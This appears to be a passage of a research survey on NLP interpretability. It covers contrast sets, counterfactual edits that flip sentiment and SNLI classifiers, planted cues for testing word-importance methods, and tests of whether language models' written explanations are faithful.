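Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had researchers edit the same 488 test reviews. In one negative review, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy". They call a text together with its edited versions a *contrast set*, and a classifier is *consistent* on the set if it labels every text in it correctly.

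BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right for 77.8% of the reviews. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% on a sample, so the edited reviews are not harder to understand. BERT's three figures imply that it got exactly one version right for about 22% of the reviews. Because the task has only two labels, it must have given both versions of those reviews the same label, even though the edits reversed the meaning for readers.

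Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A classifier that fails on one has not learned the intended distinction near that text, but it could pass without having learned it, because nobody can write every possible edit. A classifier could get both versions of the example right just by counting "sick" and "happy".

### Edited texts as training data

Kaushik and colleagues hoped that classifiers trained on edited texts would also work on other kinds of text, and for sentiment they mostly did. A BERT model trained on a mix of original and edited movie reviews scored 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 85.3% for one trained on the same number of reviews, all original.

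Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, did not find this advantage for SNLI. They trained RoBERTa either on the combined set of 8,300 original and edited pairs or on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and tested it on MNLI, a similar dataset whose premises come from ten other sources. The combined set gave no better results than the ordinary pairs. It gave better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone, but almost any larger training set would do the same. Small edits repeat most of the text, and the combined set contained only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as an ordinary set of the same size.

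One test added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which does not change the correct label. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the edited data than after training on the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The word counts in the 2019 paper support this, since "no" is among the ten words that workers most often inserted into a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

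Keeping the edits small may be part of the problem. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites for sentiment classification, and these worked better than human edits as training data in some settings.

### Edits that flip a classifier

The human editors worked without a classifier. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, search for a small edit that flips one classifier's prediction, and use that edit to explain why the classifier chose *positive* and not *negative*.

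MiCE uses a second network, the editor, to fill gaps in a text. Ross and colleagues first mask the words with the highest gradient scores in each training review and train the editor to restore them, given the label. This teaches the editor which words go with which label. To explain a prediction, they mask part of the review, give the editor the opposite label, and sample 15 ways to fill the gaps. They repeat this with different shares of the words masked, looking for a small share that still flips the prediction, and continue from the best candidates for up to three rounds.

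The classifier was a RoBERTa model with an accuracy of 95.9% on IMDB. Ross and colleagues tried MiCE on 5,000 test reviews, and it flipped the classifier's prediction for all of them. The average edit changed 17.3% of the words, or about 40 words in a typical review, which is a lot for someone to interpret. When they trained the editor on randomly masked words instead of words chosen by gradient scores, the average edit grew to 25.7%, which is some evidence that the scores pick out words that matter. They acknowledge that the search does not guarantee the smallest edit, so some of the changes may be unnecessary.

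On the 76 reviews where both MiCE and the expert edits flipped the prediction, the edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the experts had changed. As with the two workers per review, this difference does not make either edit wrong.

### Scores written in the review

In one positive review, MiCE changed the closing "7/10" to "4/10", and the prediction became negative although nearly all of the text was still praise. Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on such scores, so they checked which words MiCE had removed or inserted unusually often in the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" topped the list of removals when the target was *negative*, and "4/10" came first when it was *positive*, ahead of "ridiculous" and "horrible".

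They conclude that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a score. Later work has overstated how certain this is. The 902 edits are the smallest ones, and changing a score adds strong evidence for the other label with the least editing, so reviews with scores are probably overrepresented. A direct test would change only the score in every review that has one and count how often the prediction flips.

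The classifier's reliance on scores is reasonable on IMDB, where the labels come from star ratings, but it becomes a problem when the classifier is used on text without scores. A faithful explanation of the prediction for this review would highlight "7/10" rather than the praise.

### Language models as editors

By 2024, several programs could write such edits, but their developers had tested them on different data with different measures. In *CEval*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) compared them on IMDB and SNLI, measuring how often an edit flips a BERT classifier, how much it changes the probability of the target label, how many words it changes, and how fluent the result is. No method did well on every measure. Methods designed to flip predictions tended to write worse text, while the language model Llama 2, given a simple prompt, wrote good text but was less successful at flipping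 predictions and staying close to the original.

One example in *CEval* is the negative review "The film has funny moments and talented actors, but it feels long." The edited version ends "yet feels a bit long" and counts as positive, though a reader could reasonably disagree. The IMDB part of the comparison also uses the 488 reviews from the training half, so the ready-made BERT classifier may have been trained on the unedited versions.

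Newer language models flip a classifier's predictions on IMDB almost every time if they get several attempts. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the label is not the intended one, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The table shows how often the edits changed BERT's prediction when the language model wrote its own feedback.

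| Editor | IMDB, single attempt | IMDB, with feedback | SNLI hypothesis, single attempt | SNLI hypothesis, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 58.5% | 98.4% | 40.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 68.4% | 98.0% | 52.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 92.4% | 99.6% | 53.4% | 68.0% |

With feedback, edits to SNLI premises flipped even fewer predictions, between 57% and 64%. The language models may be part of the cause, because SNLI is hard to edit automatically. *CREST* (2023), an earlier program, skipped neutral pairs because their meaning is too subtle. BERT may also contribute to the low rates. In the experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, a BERT model trained on SNLI gave the new correct label for only 54% of human-edited premises and 74% of human-edited hypotheses. The two BERT models and the two measures differ, but even a good edit will often fail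 to flip a classifier that relies too little on the premise. This would also explain why the largest editing model did not do best.

Wang and colleagues also gave the editor importance scores from SHAP, LIME and other methods as feedback. On average, this worked no better than telling it only how confident BERT was. They report that pointing to high-scoring words is important for good edits, but these results suggest that the scores add little to what the editor can work out from BERT's confidence.

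Researchers also use edited texts as harder test sets, but low accuracy on them is easy to misread. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) treats lower classifier accuracy as better. On IMDB, it reports accuracy of 84.8% on expert edits, 88.8% on GPT-3.5's and 95.4% on GPT-4o's, which makes GPT-4o's edits the weakest test by that standard. On SNLI, accuracy was 57.4% on GPT-3.5's edits and 80.6% on GPT-4o's. GPT-3.5's pairs may be more challenging, or they may more often fail to fit the intended label.

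Telling these apart requires judging the edited text independently of the classifier. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) is about which model to use as the judge, and reports human assessments of 45 edits from each of three datasets, including SNLI. A language model can also write edits to flip its own answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) measures the success of such edits with and without the model's earlier steps in its context, since the model might answer differently when it has just written the edit.

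### What an edit shows about the model

A human edit gives evidence about which words matter to the label, but testing whether they matter to a classifier requires running it on both versions. If the prediction changes, the edited words caused the change, though perhaps only in combination. If the prediction stays the same, the classifier must have relied on something the editor left alone, or processed the new words differently from how a person would read them.

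MiCE and iFlip accept an edit only if it flips the classifier's prediction, so every edit they find gives some information about the classifier. If the correct label has not changed too, the edit has exposed a fault in the classifier. A program that gets many attempts will sometimes find such a fault by luck.

An edit that flips a classifier's prediction may not show why the classifier made its original prediction. Suppose a classifier gives each of the four negative words in the invented review "Dull story, wooden acting, awful music. Avoid." a weight of −2, and gives "10/10" a weight of +9. The smallest edit that flips the prediction adds "10/10" at the end, which raises the total from −8 to +1. This correctly shows how the classifier would respond to a written score. But the original review contained no score, so the original prediction depended entirely on the four words that the edit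 left in place.

Ross and colleagues regard the ability to insert words as an advantage, and it is one for finding faults. They trained a model for RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading tests, after placing "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence with the correct answer in 10% of the training examples. The model's test accuracy was 84%, the same as without the phrase, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. But 17.2% of the MiCE edits contained the phrase. Importance scores could not have revealed it in these texts, because they can only rank words already there.

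### Planting a cue

The phrase in the RACE experiment is a *planted cue*. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used such cues to test importance scores systematically, because different methods often give contradictory scores. For one BERT prediction about a movie-review sentence, gradients gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, integrated gradients gave it a middling one, and LIME gave it the lowest. A developer checking whether the classifier had learned something odd about Clint Eastwood would not know which score to trust.

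They used three kinds of cue, made from words that do not occur in the original data:

- *Single word*: the made-up word #0 means one label and #1 means the other.
- *Word in context*: #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third made-up word is also in the text.
- *Ordered pair*: both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate natural cues such as "3 out of 10", where no single word is enough and the order matters.

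Bastings and colleagues plant a cue by copying a random text from the dataset, inserting the made-up words at random positions, and setting the label according to the cue, regardless of the text's content. These copies make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-word cues, they also insert just one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier cannot predict the label from the presence of one made-up word alone.

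Next, they check that the classifier uses the cue. They build a test set in which every text has a cue and the cue determines the label. A classifier trained on the original data gets 50% on this set, so the ordinary words don't help predict the label. The classifiers trained with the cue get at least 99.7%, which is possible only by using the cue. Their accuracy on ordinary texts falls by at most 0.6 percentage points, so they have also learned the real task.

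A faithful ranking should therefore have the cue words at the top. The table shows the share of cue words that each method ranked at the top on IMDB, counting the top word for the single-word cue and the top two words for the others. Random scores get about 0.01 or less.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
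| Gradient, L2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, average | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

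For BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient is clearly the best method, although some researchers reject it because its scores are never negative. For the LSTM, it typically finds only one word of a two-word cue. Almost every method finds the single-word cue in the LSTM, so a test with only that cue would not have shown most of the differences between the methods.

Small choices in how a method is applied matter as much as the method itself. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their norm lowers the BERT results from nearly perfect to about 0.4. LIME found 44% of the ordered-pair words for BERT with 100 altered copies of each review and 70% with 1,000. It used ten altered copies in the DeepFaith comparison, which is a further reason to distrust its last place there.

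For BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same results as input times gradient, to two decimal places, for all three cues on all three datasets. One of BERT's first steps may explain this. It rescales the numbers that represent each word to a standard size, so halving them all barely changes the output. The output therefore hardly changes along a straight path from zero to the actual text, and averaging the slopes along the way adds no information. Starting the path from BERT's mask token avoids this problem.

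### Results on other data

The other two datasets were SST-2, with sentences of about 20 tokens, and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled toxic or not. The L2 norm found at least 99% of the cue words for BERT on both. For the LSTM on the comments, it found single-word cues only 37% of the time, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline found them every time and also found 95% of the words in two-word cues. Bastings and colleagues conclude that developers should test methods on the model and the kind of cue in question. All their figures come from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

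Recursive ROAR ranked the methods differently from the planted-cue test on a similar model, putting integrated gradients ahead of plain gradients for RoBERTa on IMDB. Both rankings can be right, because Recursive ROAR measures how well a method finds evidence throughout a review, whereas the planted-cue test checks only the one or two words that the method ranks highest.

Bastings and colleagues did not use SNLI. The paired code words that Feng and colleagues added to SNLI would suit tests of faithfulness, since a faithful method would have to highlight both words, one in each sentence.

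### Whether artificial cues are too easy

A made-up word that always determines the label, such as #0, is unusually easy for an explanation method to identify. Natural evidence, such as "sleeping" in an SNLI hypothesis or the repeated complaints in a negative review, is weaker or more spread out. A method could find #0 every time and still misjudge how much "dull", "wooden" and "awful" each contribute to a prediction.

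Bastings and colleagues answer that they aim to help developers find shortcuts, and that classifiers do learn simple ones from real data, such as relying on negation in sentence pairs or on ratings written in reviews. They made the cues unambiguous so that the right answer would be known. They kept most of the data real because results from fully artificial datasets may not apply to ordinary classifiers. They accept that other shortcuts might give different results, and that importance scores cannot show how words interact.

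This is a good defense of using the test to judge how well methods find shortcuts, but not how well they explain ordinary predictions. The drop from one-word to two-word cues is a reason for caution, because the classifiers and reviews were the same, and natural evidence is more complicated than either kind of cue. Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a method misses a word that decides the label every time, a developer has little reason to trust it with weaker evidence, although a method could in principle have trouble only with words that make the classifier extremely confident.

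## Explanations written by language models

Language models can also explain their answers in sentences. Researchers have often tested these free-text explanations on e-SNLI, because it contains more than half a million written by people. IMDB has no human explanations, so tests on its reviews have to rely on the model's own output.

### How people explained the SNLI labels

The workers who highlighted words for e-SNLI then wrote an explanation of the label. Camburu and colleagues wanted explanations that make sense on their own. For example, they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to a bare remark that the people in question might not be female. Workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that did not appear in the premise if the label was entailment, but one good reason was enough for neutral or contradiction.

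Many workers took shortcuts, for example by copying both sentences into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, searched the dataset for explanations that closely matched one, and had workers redo those explanations, which made up 11% of the total.

The team also graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those that included only some of the necessary reasons. The error rate was 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the three labels are about equally common in SNLI and their error rates average about 12%. The overall rate fits only if about one in nine of the graded pairs was an entailment. Entailment had the highest error rate partly because workers had to give every reason and often stopped after one. In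 many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also repeats most of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

Researchers still usually grade explanations by hand, because automatic scores don't work well. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with reference texts. Human explanations scored 22.51 when compared with two other human explanations of the same pair. Explanations from one of their models scored 22.40, although most of them were wrong. Abzianidze (2023) points out in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* that researchers therefore check 50 to 100 explanations themselves, which is slow, unrepresentative and hard to replicate.

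### Two early designs

One of the models that Camburu and colleagues trained on the explanations predicts a label and then writes an explanation for it. Its accuracy was 84.0%, the same as that of a model that writes no explanations. It labeled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only 34.7% of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

The second kind of model writes the explanation first, and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.7%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64.3% in the better of two versions. Writing the explanation first may not be the only reason for the improvement, because Camburu and colleagues picked the first model for its label accuracy and the second for how well it predicted the wording of human explanations.

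Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue in *NILE* that the second design does not guarantee faithful explanations, even though the label depends only on the explanation. The first network has to work out the correct label before it can write an explanation for it, and it can then signal that label through its wording, which the second network only has to recognize. The explanation need not include the first network's reasons for choosing the label.

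### Wording that reveals the label

Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the SNLI label from the human explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. RoBERTa is right about 91% of the time when given the sentence pairs instead. People tend to explain neutral labels with "just because" and "doesn't mean", entailments with "implies", and contradictions with "either" and "or". An explanation such as "A woman is a person" could support more than one label, but such cases are rare.

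This leak weakens a common test called *simulatability*, which is based on the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. The tester trains a second model, the simulator, to predict the first model's answers. The score is the simulator's accuracy with the explanations minus its accuracy without them.

On e-SNLI, a high simulatability score may show only that a model has learned how people phrase explanations for each label. Suppose a classifier answers neutral whenever the hypothesis contains "because", and a program adds the sentence "The premise doesn't mean that" to every neutral answer. The simulator will recognize every neutral answer from the added sentence, so the explanations will get an excellent score although they never mention "because".

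Kumar and Talukdar tried to prevent the leak. Their system generates three explanations for every sentence pair, one for each label, and a final network chooses among them. Since all three forms are always present, the wording can no longer reveal the answer. But they noticed that if the final network also received the sentence pair, it could use the form of each explanation to identify its label and then choose a label from the pair alone, without using the explanations' content. They therefore added training examples in which an explanation has the right form but belongs to a different pair, so that the network has to use the content as well.

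### Explaining without the premise

A second experiment by Camburu and colleagues seems more encouraging. They trained a model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and graded its explanations for the first 100 test pairs. With partial credit, the explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. A classifier given only the hypothesis labeled 66 of the same 100 pairs correctly. They conclude that annotation artifacts help a model much less in writing correct explanations than in predicting labels.

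A fairer comparison would use the results of similar models that receive both sentences, about 50 correct explanations and 80 correct labels. Without the premise, the number of correct explanations falls by about 86% and the number of correct labels by less than a fifth. The difference is still large, but part of it is unavoidable, because a correct explanation usually has to mention something in the premise, which this model did not receive.

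The result is also weak evidence about models that are given both sentences. Such a model could answer "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", and then search the premise for something a sleeping person cannot do. Its explanation would be correct but unrelated to how it chose the label.

### Inserting a word that changes the answer

To catch explanations of this kind, a tester needs to know at least one thing that influenced the model's answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues insert words into a sentence pair until the model's prediction changes. If the new explanation mentions none of the inserted words, they count it as unfaithful.

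In one pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labels the pair neutral, with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the hypothesis becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changes to contradiction, which makes sense because the suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue", the only word added.

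Atanasova and colleagues found such words in two ways. They inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and they trained a network, the editor, to suggest words that would change the answer. Both methods tried four positions per pair and four candidates for each position. These are the e-SNLI results for one of the four models they tested, which writes an explanation for each possible label before choosing one:

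| Inserted words | Pairs where the answer changed | Unfaithful explanations among these | Unfaithful explanations among all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.2% | 57.8% | 20.4% |
| From the editor | 60.0% | 45.7% | 27.4% |
| Both together | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |

For the other three models, the figure in the bottom right corner was between 31% and 36%. These percentages don't estimate how many of a model's explanations are unfaithful in general. Trying more words finds more failures, as the last row shows, and the test doesn't assess explanations for pairs where no insertion changed the answer. Atanasova and colleagues make the same point, and acknowledge that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text.

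The test checks only whether the word appears in the explanation, so "Blue people are not tall" would pass. The test could also wrongly fail an explanation that paraphrases the word, but Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations and found no such cases.

Their second test builds a new input from the explanation. Most explanations in e-SNLI follow a template, so a program can often extract the two statements that an explanation compares and turn them into a new pair. If the stated reason was sufficient, the model should give the new pair the same label as the original. In one example, the hypothesis was that some people are having a chat "before going into the work building". The model answered neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But when given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", the model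 answered entailment, which contradicts its stated reason. It may have answered neutral the first time because of the detail about the work building, which the explanation leaves out.

The program could build a new pair for only 39% to 45% of the test set. The explanations were unfaithful for 7.7% to 9.7% of all pairs, or roughly a fifth of the pairs the program could convert. The text of the paper gives a maximum of 14%, which later work repeats, but that number doesn't appear in the results table.

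### Weighing each insertion by its effect

A model can get a perfect score on the insertion test by copying the whole input into every explanation, since the inserted word will always be there. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) argues that a useful explanation has to leave out what didn't matter as well as mention what did. It also objects to counting only changes of label, because an insertion that moves a probability from 49% to 51% may then count as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% counts as irrelevant.

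Their version measures how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities, using the total variation distance from the debate over attention. It then computes the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. With p as the share of insertions that the explanations mention, the score is

(average shift when mentioned − average shift when not mentioned) / (standard deviation of all shifts) × √(p(1 − p)).

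Suppose explanations mention half of the inserted words, the average shift is 0.4 for those words and 0.2 for the others, and the standard deviation is 0.25. The score is then 0.2/0.25 × 0.5 = 0.4. A model can no longer score well by copying out the input, because mentioning every word doesn't show which ones had an effect.

One of their examples has the premise "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and the hypothesis "The horses are scrawny". Llama 2, a language model from 2023, at first explained that the horses could be scrawny or not. When "joyous" was added before "horses", the model's probabilities shifted by 0.7 and it explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. This is poor reasoning, since a thin horse can be happy. But the added word did change the model's answer and appears in the explanation, so the example counts in favor of faithfulness.

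Siegel and colleagues prompted three sizes of Llama 2 with 20 solved examples that included human explanations. They tested the models both with the answer before the explanation and with the answer after it.

| Model and order | Accuracy on e-SNLI | Unfaithful by the insertion test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, answer first | 57.7% | 32.5% | 0.245 |
| 7 billion, explanation first | 47.6% | 43.5% | 0.141 |
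| 13 billion, answer first | 67.1% | 39.4% | 0.227 |
| 13 billion, explanation first | 55.5% | 45.5% | 0.189 |
| 70 billion, answer first | 85.5% | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| 70 billion, explanation first | 74.9% | 37.2% | 0.304 |

The two measures can disagree badly. On the older insertion test, the largest model did better on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, than on e-SNLI, with 24.1% unfaithful on ECQA. But its correlation on ECQA was only 0.083, because its explanations repeated much of the question.

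The correlation of 0.411 could reflect either faithfulness or separate competence at classifying and explaining. The six rows fall in the same order by accuracy as by correlation, except for one neighboring pair. A model that is good at classification will change its answer when an inserted word changes the meaning, and a model that is good at writing explanations will mention that word because a reader would find it relevant. The changed answers and the mentions would correlate even if the explanation had no connection to how the model reached its answer.

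### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduces CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't require editing the input. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the model's answer and to each word of the explanation. It then averages each input word's contributions across the explanation and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. The score is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if words that favored the answer worked against the explanation.

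In the earlier pair about a man who inspects a uniform and a man who is sleeping, a model might base its answer on "sleeping" alone but write an explanation that depends equally on "inspects" and "sleeping". The contributions of the two words are then (0, 1) for the answer and (0.5, 0.5) for the explanation, and the score is 0.71. An explanation that depended only on "inspects" would score 0.

Parcalabescu and Frank regard similar contributions of the input words to the answer and to the explanation as a necessary condition for faithfulness. This condition is too strict, because even an accurate explanation needs a subject, and a word like "man" can shape the sentence without having affected the answer. They also estimate the contributions by hiding parts of the input, which has all the difficulties of deletion, and they try only about twice as many combinations as there are words, which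 is a small sample.

They then ran their measure and the existing tests on the same 11 models, using 100 pairs from e-SNLI. Several of the tests are for chain-of-thought, where the model reasons in writing before it answers. These are the results for three of the models. In every row but the first, percentages are the share of explanations that pass.

| Test | Llama 2, 7 billion | Mistral chat model, 7 billion | GPT-2 |
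|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answer first | 23% | 54% | 37% |
| Inserting a word | 65% | 60% | 58% |
| Suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt | 1% | 47% | 100% |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 53% | 32% | 0% |
| Adding a mistake to the reasoning | 58% | 26% | 0% |
| Rewording the reasoning | 47% | 59% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scores either 0% or 100% on every chain-of-thought test in the table because its answers hardly change when its input or reasoning does. It scores 100% on tests where a suggested answer should have no effect, and 0% on tests where a mistake in its own reasoning should change its answer.

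The models' low accuracy is a further problem. Random guessing gets a third of the sentence pairs right, and most of the 11 models scored only slightly above that or below it, because their prompts contained no solved examples. Explanations of nearly random answers may not resemble explanations from a model that can do the task.

### Models that test their own explanations of reviews

Many language models are available only through a chat interface, without the probabilities that the last two measures need. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed tests for this situation and ran them on the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, among other data. They asked for explanations specific enough to check:

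- A *counterfactual*: the model edits the review, with as few changes as possible, so that its sentiment becomes the opposite.
- A *word list*: the model lists the most important words, without which nobody could determine the sentiment. A program then replaces them with a marker for redacted text.
- A *redaction*: the model replaces the important words itself.

They then start a new conversation, so that the model has no record of the request, and ask it to classify the altered review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown. The counterfactual passes if the model gives the opposite label. The other two pass if the model can no longer classify the review. Reviews that the model misclassified at the start don't count.

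On IMDB, Llama 2 and Mistral consistently wrote counterfactuals that were faithful by this standard, while Falcon, a third family of models, never did well. Mistral was by far the best at listing important words, and the larger Falcon model was best at redacting them. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust such explanations in general.

The paper's printed example shows that an explanation can pass the test without revealing why the model chose its original label. A reviewer calls a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and complains that it seems to take place in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. Asked for a minimal edit, Llama 2 wrote an almost entirely new review, which calls the film thrilling and "a must-see for anyone interested in Australian history". The explanation passed because the model labeled this review positive in a new conversation. That makes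 it accurate about the model's behavior, but any enthusiastic review would have passed. Because nearly every sentence changed, the edit doesn't show whether the accent, the setting or the word "awful" had mattered.

Tests based on removing words are hard to pass on IMDB because reviewers repeat their opinions, so a model has to find nearly all the evidence before the sentiment becomes impossible to determine. A model that correctly listed five words it had relied on would fail if a sixth still revealed the sentiment. The largest version of Llama 2 failed on IMDB but passed on bAbI, a set of artificial stories in which, as Madsen and colleagues point out, only two words matter to each answer. They interpret this as a difference in how faithful the model is on the two tasks, but the number of words it has to find could explain the results equally well.

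The option to answer "unknown" also needs a control, since a model might choose it just because a text has many redaction marks. Only a comparison with the same number of randomly redacted words would rule this out.

### Consistency is not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object to all of these tests, including their own, because the tests compare some of a model's outputs with others. These outputs can be consistent when the answer and the explanation come from separate processes, which may not even use the same weights. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call the tests measures of *self-consistency* and regard measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

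How well a model's behavior can confirm its explanation depends on the kind of explanation. If a model writes that changing one word would change its answer, changing the word and running the model again is enough to test this. Madsen and colleagues rely on such tests, and suggest that a model could explain itself faithfully without access to its own workings if it imitated people well enough at both answering and explaining. Consistent behavior is much weaker evidence that a model answered "contradiction" because nobody can sleep and inspect a uniform at the same time, since the model could have learned from people both to give that answer and to write that explanation.

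The tests are more useful for finding faulty explanations than for confirming good ones. If the answer changes because of the word "blue" but the explanation is about height, the explanation is faulty, whatever happens inside the model.

Some researchers now study the model's internal features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing. It then removes those features while the model answers directly, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. These experiments use LogiQA, a set of logic questions, rather than e-SNLI. A large fall shows that the answer depends on features the two processes share, but not that the written reasoning describes those features correctly.

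*Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the objection to consistency precise for models that write an intermediate result before deciding. Agreement between the result and the decision is not enough, because the model may have taken a shortcut from the input to the same decision. The paper also changes the intermediate result and checks whether the decision changes accordingly. This test is stronger, but the early e-SNLI design would pass it easily because its label depends entirely on the explanation. Kumar and Talukdar's objection would still apply, because a label hidden in the explanation's wording also changes when someone rewrites the explanation.

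### Testing the tests

Researchers could settle some of these arguments if they had explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce such explanations by changing what a model treats as fact. They make one version of a model for which Berlin is the capital of France and another for which it is London. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. For the first version, a good measure should score the explanation about Berlin higher than the one about London.

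The test covered seven measures, two models and four tasks on facts, analogies, counting and questions that need several steps. The score is the share of pairs in which a measure rates the faithful explanation higher, so choosing at random would score 0.5. Only rewording the reasoning scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, and its advantage was statistically significant in five of them. CC-SHAP, applied to explanations written after the answer, ranged from 0.345 to 0.898. The insertion test scored exactly zero every time, and simulatability never scored above 0.08.

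Those last figures are so low largely because of how successes are counted. A measure succeeds only if it gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as a failure. The insertion test can only pass or fail an explanation, so it produces a tie whenever it fails both. A test that passed and failed explanations at random would score 0.25 instead of 0.5. The zeros are still a poor result, since they show that the insertion test never identified the faithful explanation, but they don't show that it rated the unfaithful one higher.

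The same point applies to their finding that graded measures do better than pass/fail ones. One test replaces the written reasoning with dots. For one model, its score on factual questions rose from 0.008 to 0.824 when they measured the change in probability instead of the change in answer. Breaking ties at random would be expected to produce about 0.5 of such a gain. The rest is a real improvement for that model, but the other model scored only 0.280 on the same questions.

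The method also depends on whether altering the facts in a model succeeds. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities that each altered model assigned to the explanations. The supposedly faithful explanation was more probable nearly always for factual questions but less than half the time for analogies, so the results on analogies are doubtful.

None of the four tasks resembles SNLI, where the answer depends on how two sentences relate and not on a single replaceable fact. Planting cues would be a natural substitute for replacing facts, because a faithful explanation would have to mention the cue.

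### Studies since 2025

Newer work still uses the old tests. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has models revise their own explanations and evaluates the results with the insertion test, using 20 insertions per example.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses e-SNLI to test whether adding explanations to the solved examples in a prompt helps a model answer new questions more accurately. The explanations often helped on classification tasks. Those written by another language model compared well with human ones and cost much less.

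Choosing prompt examples whose explanations scored highest for faithfulness improved accuracy only slightly on average and lowered it on some tasks. Faithfulness was scored with two measures, one of them from Madsen and colleagues. The measures often gave conflicting results about which explanations were faithful, so the choice of measure changed which examples went into the prompt.

Dhaini and colleagues took examples the model had got wrong and had it write a new explanation for the correct label. This complicates the result, because such an explanation justifies an answer the model did not give. It may be good teaching material, but it is unclear what it would mean for it to be faithful. Sun's 2026 thesis also includes a method for checking measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness, so the reliability of the tests has itself become a research topic.

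### How accurate language models are on the two datasets

Published accuracies for recent models are scarce. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose developers had reported a result on any dataset of this type, and the dataset was not SNLI. They tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on SNLI with no solved examples in the prompt. They did much better with one example, and the improvement leveled off at about ten. Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison also used no examples, which may be why so many of its models scored close to chance.

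In the experiments on explanations, the largest Llama 2 model had the highest accuracy on SNLI, at 85.5%. RoBERTa had reached 91% in 2019 after training on the dataset, and trained RoBERTa models had already reached 95% to 96% on IMDB. Much stronger models have since replaced Llama 2.

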